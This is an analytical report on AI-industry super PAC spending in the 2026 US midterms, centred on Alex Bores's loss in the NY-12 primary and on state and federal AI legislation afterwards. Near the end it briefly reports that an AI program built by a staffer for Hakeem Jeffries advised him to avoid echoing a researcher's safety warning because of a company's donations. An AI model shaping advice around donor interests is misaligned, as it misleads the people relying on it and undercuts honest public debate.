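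Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House whom OpenAI had just hired, wrote on X that it wasn't "crazy" to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, and suggested that Lasher could do the industry more harm. Politico said this was because Lasher, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centers. That contrast is doubtful, since Bores had co-sponsored the one-year moratorium that the state legislature passed in June.

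Joshua Achiam of OpenAI expected candidates to start rejecting AI money. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that he did not expect another battle like the one in NY-12. He said it was the only race until then in which the two AI camps had fought over the same seat. AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who usually win.

### A choice between two supporters of the same law

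The result is poor evidence of what voters thought about AI regulation, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the law that Bores wrote. Together the two men took 74 percent of the vote, but nothing suggests that most of their voters were thinking of the act. If a serious candidate had opposed it, the primary would have been a rough test of its popularity, though only among Manhattan Democrats, who are an unusual group of voters.

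Other politicians could learn more from the race than pollsters could. A state legislator considering an AI bill wants to know how risky it would be to sponsor one. In NY-12, the industry's donors attacked Bores, who wrote such a bill, and he lost narrowly even though his allies outspent them by more than two to one. A cautious legislator might decide that even that much support wouldn't be enough to protect them.

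But Lasher had put his name on the same bill, and Leading the Future spent nothing against him. For an ambitious legislator, the lesson may have been that it was safest to co-sponsor AI bills and let someone else lead. One election can't show how many legislators drew that lesson, but if many did, the campaign against Bores would have worked as a deterrent even though it didn't change how NY-12's representative was likely to vote in Congress.

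By contrast, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, won his state Senate primary on June 23, the same day Bores lost. Fiefia had written a bill requiring AI companies to disclose more about their models, and the White House had pressed him to drop it. He made his defiance part of his campaign and criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. According to Axios, he said he would keep working on AI because "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't".

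Fiefia's win shows that a Republican can support AI regulation against a Republican president's wishes and still win the party's primary. In some ways he faced a harder test than Bores, since nearly all of the NY-12 candidates were competing to oppose Trump. But his win doesn't show how $8 million in attack ads affects a candidate, because Axios reported no comparable campaign against him. He was also running for a state office, where voters may care more about local issues than about AI.

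AI figured more directly in another Utah race that day, in which state legislator Karianne Lisonbee failed to unseat Congressman Blake Moore. She challenged him partly over Stratos, a proposed data center that had drawn protests over its size and water use. Moore did not oppose the project. He said data centers mattered for national security and that local communities should have a say over water and other resources. His victory suggests that anger about a data center was not enough by itself to defeat an incumbent, at least in a Republican primary.

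### Why the networks' win rates mislead

Both networks had excellent records in the primaries. By July 9, according to CNBC, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates for Congress. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and one had lost: Jesse Jackson Jr., who ran for his old House seat in Illinois with $1.4 million in support from the network. If Bores's defeat counts as a success, the network got the result it wanted in 26 of 27 contests. Public First had spent in 11 races and got the result it wanted in all but NY-12.

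These figures mostly measure how well the networks picked favorites. If 26 candidates each start with a 95 percent chance of winning, about 25 of them will win even without super PAC spending.

The crypto network Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, has a much weaker record when only competitive races are counted. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) separated the races by how close experts expected them to be. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. White argues that crypto groups give fairly small sums to likely winners to reward their loyalty and improve the groups' records.

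Counting races also ignores how much a group spent on each one. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races by July, but it had spent about two-thirds of its money on the one it lost. White's tracker shows a similar gap for crypto and AI groups combined. In *Election results*, White compared their primary spending in 88 seats with the outcomes. The groups got the result they wanted in 80, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side.

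A group can gain from supporting a candidate who was going to win anyway. A new member of Congress may remember who paid for the ads and be more willing to listen when an AI bill comes up. Leading the Future may have wanted that goodwill more than it wanted to change election results, and its win rate doesn't show whether it earned any goodwill.

A seat that is safe for one party can still have a contested primary, as NY-12 did. Fox News reported that the network would spend $1.5 million on three Republicans in contested primaries for reliably Republican seats in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. In Montana's 1st district, Al Olszewski lost to the network's candidate, Aaron Flint, by 30 points after a super PAC funded by OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on ads. "There was no way as a grassroots person that I could compete," Olszewski said, according to ArcaMax. The ads may well have helped Flint,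 but Trump had also endorsed him, and ads alone are unlikely to explain such a large margin.

The primary wins are also weak evidence of what voters thought of AI or a national framework for it, because the ads often avoided the subject. Fortune (2026) reported that in the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups mentioned their industries only occasionally and mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies.

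### The networks change tactics

After the primaries, the AI networks had money but used little of it in close races. In mid-July, Leading the Future's main super PAC held $31.5 million, and its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, promised to keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", Axios reported. The three Public First super PACs held about $2.1 million between them. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind them, had said it had raised far more and could refill their accounts. It had done so in the spring with nearly $10 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC.

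The fundraising partly supports Carson's claim of a "strategic victory". Axios reported that Public First Action's organizers attributed their late-June fundraising surge to a backlash against the industry's attacks on supporters of regulation, though they had an obvious interest in that explanation. The new money did not come from Anthropic, and the donors' reasons for giving are not public.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept analysis of federal records and independent race ratings, Sledge (2026) found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. The $21.3 million excludes spending by the smaller pro-Bores groups and is consistent with the lower of the published counts of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending.

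Leading the Future could have afforded to spend more on the general election. It had spent $7.4 million on those races by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash, according to a summary of The Intercept's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept also found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

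Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, thought the industry had finally noticed its own unpopularity. He said companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The network also mostly backs candidates in safe seats, where the primary is the only contest worth paying for, so it would spend less in the fall whatever voters thought of AI. That could explain some of the caution, but not why the network also stayed out of most of the close races with tens of millions of dollars in the bank.

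*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Since OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, Altman was in effect criticizing a colleague's project. His remark fits Carson's claim that OpenAI was moving away from the network, but it does not show that Public First was the reason.

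Achiam's prediction is hard to test, because candidates can't refuse help from a super PAC. They can only denounce the ads or return donations from individual employees. So AI super PACs' eventual spending on 68 congressional seats doesn't prove him wrong. Congressman Sam Liccardo of California was looking for a compromise. He was trying to steer small amounts of tech money to fellow Democrats, on the theory that voters would mind it less than billionaire-size sums, The Information reported.

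The anonymous source who expected no more attacks like the one on Bores was right. Leading the Future's network had promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians across the country, but Bores was the only candidate it spent money against. By early December, it had spent $37.6 million in 50 races, with $8.2 million going to oppose Bores and the rest to support candidates, according to Tech Influence Watch, the tracker that White runs.

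Kovacevich was also right, since no later race drew close to $27 million from AI groups. The rematch Carson hoped for in Colorado did not happen either, judging by White's account of that race, which mentions no money from Leading the Future. The closest thing to a second clash was in North Carolina's 1st district. Leading the Future helped the Republican Laurie Buckhout in her primary there, and Guardrails Alliance, the union-backed group that had supported Bores, opposed her in the general election. Together the two groups spent about $1.1 million, roughly 4 percent of the NY-12 total.

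### South Carolina

AI super PACs spent about $79 million on House and Senate races over the whole cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch figures cited by Stan. Jenkins (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, using the same tracker, that the PACs had spent $55.5 million by mid-August. About a third of the final total went to the NY-12 primary.

The largest AI investment in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two super PACs in the Leading the Future network spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost on November 3 to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". White put the AI spending at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the election, and her tracker showed $5.2 million a month later, probably because of late reports. These totals include spending on the August Republican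 runoff as well as the general election.

The network probably saw little risk at first. Graham was running for the seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, with Trump's endorsement, and in August she looked heavily favored. Democrats had not won a Senate election in South Carolina since 1998, according to Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026). The race became competitive later.

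Part of the money came from Building the Future, an arm of the network that supports data centers. It started advertising only in mid-October and spent $2.5 million. Leading the Future was therefore still trying new things in the last three weeks, even as it stayed out of most close races. But it was helping a candidate whose opponent was already attacking her over data centers. The nickname doesn't prove that data centers decided the race, and an upset this large must have had several causes.

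### Competitive races, without the crypto money

White's results in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) are the most detailed public record of how tech money fared, but the headline figures combine AI with crypto. By White's count, crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races with results by the morning of November 4. They had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones.

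Most of that was crypto money. In Ohio alone, crypto groups spent more than $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. AI groups were active in nine of the 12 races. The table shows only the AI groups' spending, using White's figures from that morning. She counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning toward one party.

| Race | AI group | Spending | Did its side win in November? |
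|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future network | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 on the side of Ashley Hinson (R) | No |
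| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and possibly others | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | No |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First network | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future network | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
| Colorado 8th | Public First network | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Yes |
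| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First network | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Yes |

By this count, AI groups spent about $7.6 million on sides that lost and $2.5 million on sides that won, so about three-quarters went to losing sides. The totals are small enough that one race can change the split considerably. Without South Carolina, it would be about $3.5 million to $2.5 million. Some of the spending on losing sides also achieved its immediate aim, since Marques and Buckhout won their primaries before losing in November.

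Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, is not part of either network. It ran an ad in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate the technology for their own benefit. Its candidate also lost, though Kansas rarely elects Democrats to the Senate.

Every losing side in the table was Republican. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night, and in a year like that most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever paid for their ads. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans supported by either AI camp also lost. The AI groups' poor results in November are better evidence that they backed the losing party than that their support hurt candidates.

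Leading the Future leaned further toward Republicans as the year went on. By July, according to Tech Influence Watch, it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. By December, the figures were $18.8 million and $10.6 million. The money for Graham would account for more than half of the increase on the Republican side. The shift was poorly timed for a network that presents itself as bipartisan and needs votes from whichever party controls Congress.

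The Public First network did somewhat better in close races, getting the result it wanted in two out of three. Its best result was in Colorado, where Rutinel unseated Evans. So a state legislator who had written an AI bill did reach Congress in 2026, by winning a seat from the other party. But Leading the Future had not singled out Rutinel as it had Bores, so his win doesn't show that a candidate can survive a campaign like the one against Bores. In Alabama, the network's candidate lost to Democrat Shomari Figures, who held his seat even though the district's new lines favored Republicans.

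The network spent about $1.8 million in those three races and roughly $15 million on Bores. Its Republican arm, Defending Our Values, spent $7.4 million across the cycle, according to Tech Influence Watch, which means that much of its spending went to races White did not consider close. An assessment of Public First's year therefore depends mainly on how one views NY-12.

Four competitive races were still too close to call when White published her list. One was Montana's 1st district, where Flint had won the primary with Leading the Future's help. Fox News had described the district as reliably Republican a few months earlier.

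Brown's victory in Ohio matters to the AI dispute, even though no AI group was behind the spending there, because Leading the Future had modeled itself on the crypto network that took credit for Brown's defeat in 2024. White argues that the crypto industry's influence in Congress depends on members fearing it. After the 2026 elections, members had seen the crypto industry's most expensive threat fail. They had seen AI groups carry out a similar threat once, against Bores, but the winner of that primary also supported the same AI law.

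### Votes on data centers

On November 3, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These votes measured opinion about the industry more directly than any of the congressional races, because voters were not also weighing a candidate's party, age or personality.

The votes were about data centers, however, which the RAISE Act does not address. Someone may vote against a data center because of electricity bills, noise or water and have no view on whether an AI developer should publish a safety plan. The votes were also probably held in places where a project had already caused trouble, so 40 out of 41 overstates the opposition nationwide.

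Still, the results suggest that Teboe was partly right in June when he predicted that candidates everywhere would have to answer for AI. Chow also wrote that anger over data centers shaped important midterm races. But the issue put to voters was usually construction near their homes, not the job losses Teboe had in mind or the catastrophic risks that Bores's law addresses. The NY-12 race probably caused little of this, since voters in Utah were fighting over the Stratos project before Bores lost.

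Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his race had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That is plausible for politicians and journalists. A national survey of the same people's views on AI before and after June could have shown whether the spending also made the issue more important to voters, and how much of any change was due to data centers instead.

### How the networks described their results

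Public First called the midterm results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The industry did lose its biggest bet, and several candidates it opposed or ignored will be in Congress. But "crushing" is too strong, because Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Public First's own money also had little to do with the outcome. The candidate it spent the most to support that year lost in June, and a Republican it had supported lost in November.

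Leading the Future judges itself by a different standard. In the summer, its spokespeople talked about building a "deep bench" of allies and supporting candidates who want one national framework. By that standard, it can point to dozens of successful candidates. Most of the people it supported were favorites, however, and White found that AI and crypto groups won every race they were already expected to win. This win rate doesn't show whether the new members will vote for the framework the network wants.

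Stan reported that the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. That would more than cover two campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

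## Lasher's positions and AI law after the election

Micah Lasher takes office on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Bores wrote that law and Lasher co-sponsored it, so the primary probably affected how much work NY-12's representative will put into AI more than how he will vote on it.

State and federal lawmakers kept writing AI rules after Bores lost, and some federal proposals now go further than the bill that made him a target. But much of that work began before the vote, and some followed events unrelated to NY-12.

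### Lasher's record and Bores's platform

Lasher has a short record on AI because he has been a legislator for less than two years. He co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Politico reported that he supports a moratorium on data centers. In April 2025, he also co-sponsored a bill to audit New York's subsidy deal with Tesla. The bill was unrelated to AI, but it put him in opposition to Elon Musk.

From 2017 to 2020, Lasher ran policy and communications at Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs while the company was planning a high-tech neighborhood on Toronto's waterfront. The plan set off a long dispute over surveillance, and the company offered to hand the data it gathered in public spaces to an independent trust. Alphabet canceled the project, citing the economy.

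| Issue | Lasher | Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for advanced AI | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Wrote the RAISE Act and said the final law didn't go far enough |
| Federal preemption | Co-sponsored a law that a broad federal ban would override | One national standard on most questions, with states usually free to pass stronger rules |
| Data centers | Supports a moratorium | Co-sponsored New York's one-year pause; wanted faster federal permits for developers that use mostly renewable power and pay for the grid |
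| Jobs | Promised not to take his cues from AI companies | Said nobody had a full answer; suggested requiring taxi medallions for another generation |
| Children | Made the same promise | Built a coalition for the RAISE Act that included groups concerned with chatbots in schools |
| Experience in tech | Policy and communications | Master's degree in computer science; data scientist and manager at Palantir |
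| Main reason for running | To fight the Trump administration | Technology's effect on democracy, with AI a main reason for leaving Albany |

Bores and Lasher have both backed a pause on data centers, so any real difference between them may be over federal policy. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has a bill that would halt data center construction nationwide until the country has strong AI safeguards. Her office listed nine cosponsors, including Dan Goldman of neighboring NY-10 but not Nadler. Bores's plan to speed up permits for cleaner data centers would be hard to combine with such a ban. If Ocasio-Cortez reintroduces the bill in 2027, Lasher will have to decide whether his support for a moratorium extends to it.

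Lasher's position on preemption is also less clear than that of Bores, who had said in advance roughly what he would accept. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so he has an obvious reason to oppose a federal law that would override it, but co-sponsoring a state bill doesn't commit him to anything in Congress. He could reasonably vote to replace the RAISE Act with a stronger federal law.

Lasher made his promise on jobs and children in his election-night speech, without proposing any policies. Bores had published a detailed AI plan.

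Bores would have brought to Congress technical knowledge, a network of state legislators working on AI, and a reason to spend his time on the subject. Lasher's stated priority is Trump. At a fundraiser in June, a guest asked for his position on AI in the last question of the event, after his stump speech, according to the host's account in Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*. One event is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the rest of his campaign, in which he discussed AI mostly in terms of who was funding Bores.

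Lasher's committee seats will affect how much he can do about AI. House leaders sent the main AI safety bill of 2026 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Parties seldom give first-term members seats on Energy and Commerce, one of the most sought-after committees, so Bores might not have got one either. House Democrats usually settle new members' assignments around the start of a Congress, and Lasher's were still open in early December. His interest in investigating the administration would fit the Judiciary Committee better than either committee that received the AI bill.

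### Whether state lawmakers held back

Bores warned during the campaign that the spending against him would deter state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). If he was right, legislators should have become more cautious after Leading the Future named him as its target in November 2025, and again after he lost on June 23, 2026.

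The threat alone did not stop several important bills. New York's legislature passed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a stronger safety bill, shortly before early June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) described an "unusually active few weeks" for AI safety policy at that time. On June 4, at the height of the campaign against Bores, New York legislators passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would pause new AI data centers for one year, according to Earthjustice's *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*. They also passed a bill, co-sponsored by Bores, that would require companies making synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous pathogens.

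Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, after Bores lost. In an essay for Transformer, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it the nation's first law requiring annual independent safety audits of leading AI labs (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Bores had dropped a requirement for outside audits from his own bill.

The signing is still weak evidence that the super PACs' spending failed to deter politicians from regulating AI. Legislators had voted on the bill before the NY-12 primary, and by July both OpenAI and Leading the Future's nonprofit arm had endorsed it, so signing it carried little political risk.

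New York's preparations for the RAISE Act also prove little, because the state was carrying out an existing law. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large AI developers by November. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, California officials are further along with the similar SB 53, and their choices will influence how other governments implement such laws.

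An anonymous source guessed in December 2025 that the super PAC had scared Governor Hochul into weakening the RAISE Act. On July 14, three weeks after the primary, she imposed a one-year pause on large data centers by executive order instead of signing the legislature's bill (Hughes (2026), *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). It was the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the country, according to King (2026), *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. The legislature's bill was still awaiting her decision on September 2 (Hughes (2026), *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

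If Hochul feared the industry, that evidently did not stop her from restricting data centers in an election year. But she justified the order by citing utility bills, water and noise, which worry many people who have never thought about AI safety. The order was also fairly mild. Axios' *Hochul's business-friendly data center plan* (2026) noted that some progressive Democrats wanted a longer pause, or one that would last until developers met AI safety goals. Hochul may still be wary of telling OpenAI or Google which models they can release.

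Trahan wrote in a December 1 essay that Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act and that legislators in Massachusetts and elsewhere were asking "how far they can go, not whether to go at all". She is a leading supporter of AI regulation and has an interest in describing the movement as strong, so the bills that states introduce in 2027 will be better evidence of its strength than her essay.

At least one candidate still took a tough position on AI. On June 29, six days after Bores lost, The New Republic reported that Abdul El-Sayed, who was running in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, had released an AI plan even tougher than Bernie Sanders's (Janssen (2026), *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*). El-Sayed was competing for left-wing votes and had presumably begun the plan before June 23, but his decision to go ahead suggests he didn't think Bores's views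 on AI had caused the defeat.

The second half of 2026 offers little evidence of whether the spending deterred state legislators from pursuing AI bills. Most legislatures finish their main business by early summer and start again in January, so few legislators had a chance to introduce or drop a bill after the primary. Those who did drop one had little reason to say so, and no prominent case has come to light of a legislator blaming the Bores race.

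A better test would compare the AI safety bills introduced in early 2027 with those introduced in early 2026, and count how many of the 2026 sponsors sponsored one again. It would have to account for the midterm results and the year's other AI news, both of which made regulation more attractive. It would also miss legislators who had never sponsored an AI bill and quietly decided not to start.

### Congress and federal preemption

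As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, when Trump issued his executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase a state's AI laws, which would leave preemption to Congress.

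Members of Congress produced several proposals in 2026. The table leaves out bills that deal only with data centers.

| Date | Proposal | What it would do | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Great American AI Act, a House draft | Set rules for the most advanced models, along with measures on workforce training and cybersecurity | Would override state laws for three years |
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Require safety disclosures, independent evaluation and incident reports from the largest developers | Would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers |
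| September | Senate draft | Create a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models | Would override state AI laws |
| November 19 | House outline from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Serve as the basis for a broad AI safety bill | To be settled in the bill itself |

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, were behind the first two proposals. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought their June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By July, the two lawmakers had narrowed the preemption, leaving states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. This change answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

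Trahan and Obernolte therefore conceded more to the states in the month after Bores lost. Leading the Future would have wanted a deterrent to have the opposite effect. But the two representatives were responding to criticism of the June text, and nothing suggests that they would have acted differently if Bores had won.

The FRONTIER Act would still override much of what Bores achieved in Albany, because the RAISE Act covers the same catastrophic risks. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would set a uniform standard and prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". Leading the Future had made the same complaint about the RAISE Act. One supporter, quoted in a release archived by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, developers could spend months under neither set of rules.

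Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, which went to committee on the day they introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That was still the last action listed in September. The bill expires with the current Congress on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first.

Congressional interest in AI rose in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the technology. Stan (2026) described the Senate draft that month in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters. Two days later, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

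In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) also found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but warned that regulation might take time. By the end of the month, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

After the election, Beyer released an outline of what he and his cosponsors, Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, called "sweeping" safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Trahan said she was strengthening the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest labs and require developers to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government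 could order a developer to fix specific problems, or pause a model if the developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk.

Two of those ideas resemble the RAISE Act's release ban and early reporting of dangerous events, both of which Hochul took out. A year and a half after New York's legislature passed those provisions, members of Congress were proposing federal powers to stop dangerous models. It is hard to believe that the campaign against Bores scared Washington away from his ideas, although senior Democrats could have proposed more without it.

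One odd hint of caution among party leaders came from an AI program that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, built to read lawmakers' posts and draft lines for him. In September, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats (Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*). Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and never used its material. Anyone who followed the advice would have done so to avoid offending a company associated with Bores's supporters, rather than to avoid an attack from Leading the Future.

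Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and will then choose committee chairs, call hearings and decide which bills get a vote. A preemption law without substantial safety rules will then have little chance. Republicans run Congress until January, so supporters of preemption have a few weeks to attach it to a must-pass bill, as they tried to in 2025.

Passing new rules will be harder than blocking preemption, because Trump can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House if every member votes. House Democrats cast 262 votes when they nominated Jeffries for speaker on November 18, so they would need nearly 30 Republicans. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster.

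Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw the veto as a reason for Congress to write light rules. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light rules anyway, but the veto does constrain Congress. It may constrain a bill on catastrophic risk less than other AI bills. Politico reported in June that the White House had become more interested in regulating the most advanced models since Leading the Future first targeted Bores, and that OpenAI now supported mandatory federal reviews of them.

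Lasher could therefore have to choose, early in his first term, between a federal safety law with some Republican support and the RAISE Act, the state law he co-sponsored. Bores would have faced the same choice, but as the act's author he could have told colleagues, with more authority than Lasher, whether the federal law was worth giving up the state one.

### Bores since the primary

On September 15, after losing the primary, Bores launched Who Decides, an AI policy nonprofit, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the group had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027. It is one of several groups trying to shape the Democratic Party's AI policy before the 2028 presidential election.

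The group plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there. Bores wants to bring together advocacy groups that Democrats trust and help them agree on "a shared floor of an agenda" without writing it for them. He says 55 organizations joined the coalition for the RAISE Act. He does not expect to match Leading the Future's spending, and told Gioino that he wished he had the resources.

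Bores said in September that he had heard from seven major presidential candidates since the primary, and from 16 members of Congress in the week or so after Coxon resigned. This suggests that his defeat did not make AI regulation look politically toxic. But private conversations carry little political risk, and the figures come from Bores himself.

Bores argues that the public already agrees with him, and says 80 percent of Americans want more regulation of AI. Gioino pointed to a lower figure from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which found early in 2026 that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. Gioino also compared AI with gun control, where most Americans have long wanted stricter laws but Congress has rarely passed any.

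Bores answers that opinions on AI are not yet as fixed as opinions on older issues, and that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". He told Gioino that he would talk to politicians of any party, but everyone who had contacted him by then was a Democrat. Those contacts may be enough to influence the Democratic platform in 2028. Any AI law that Congress passes before then will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.
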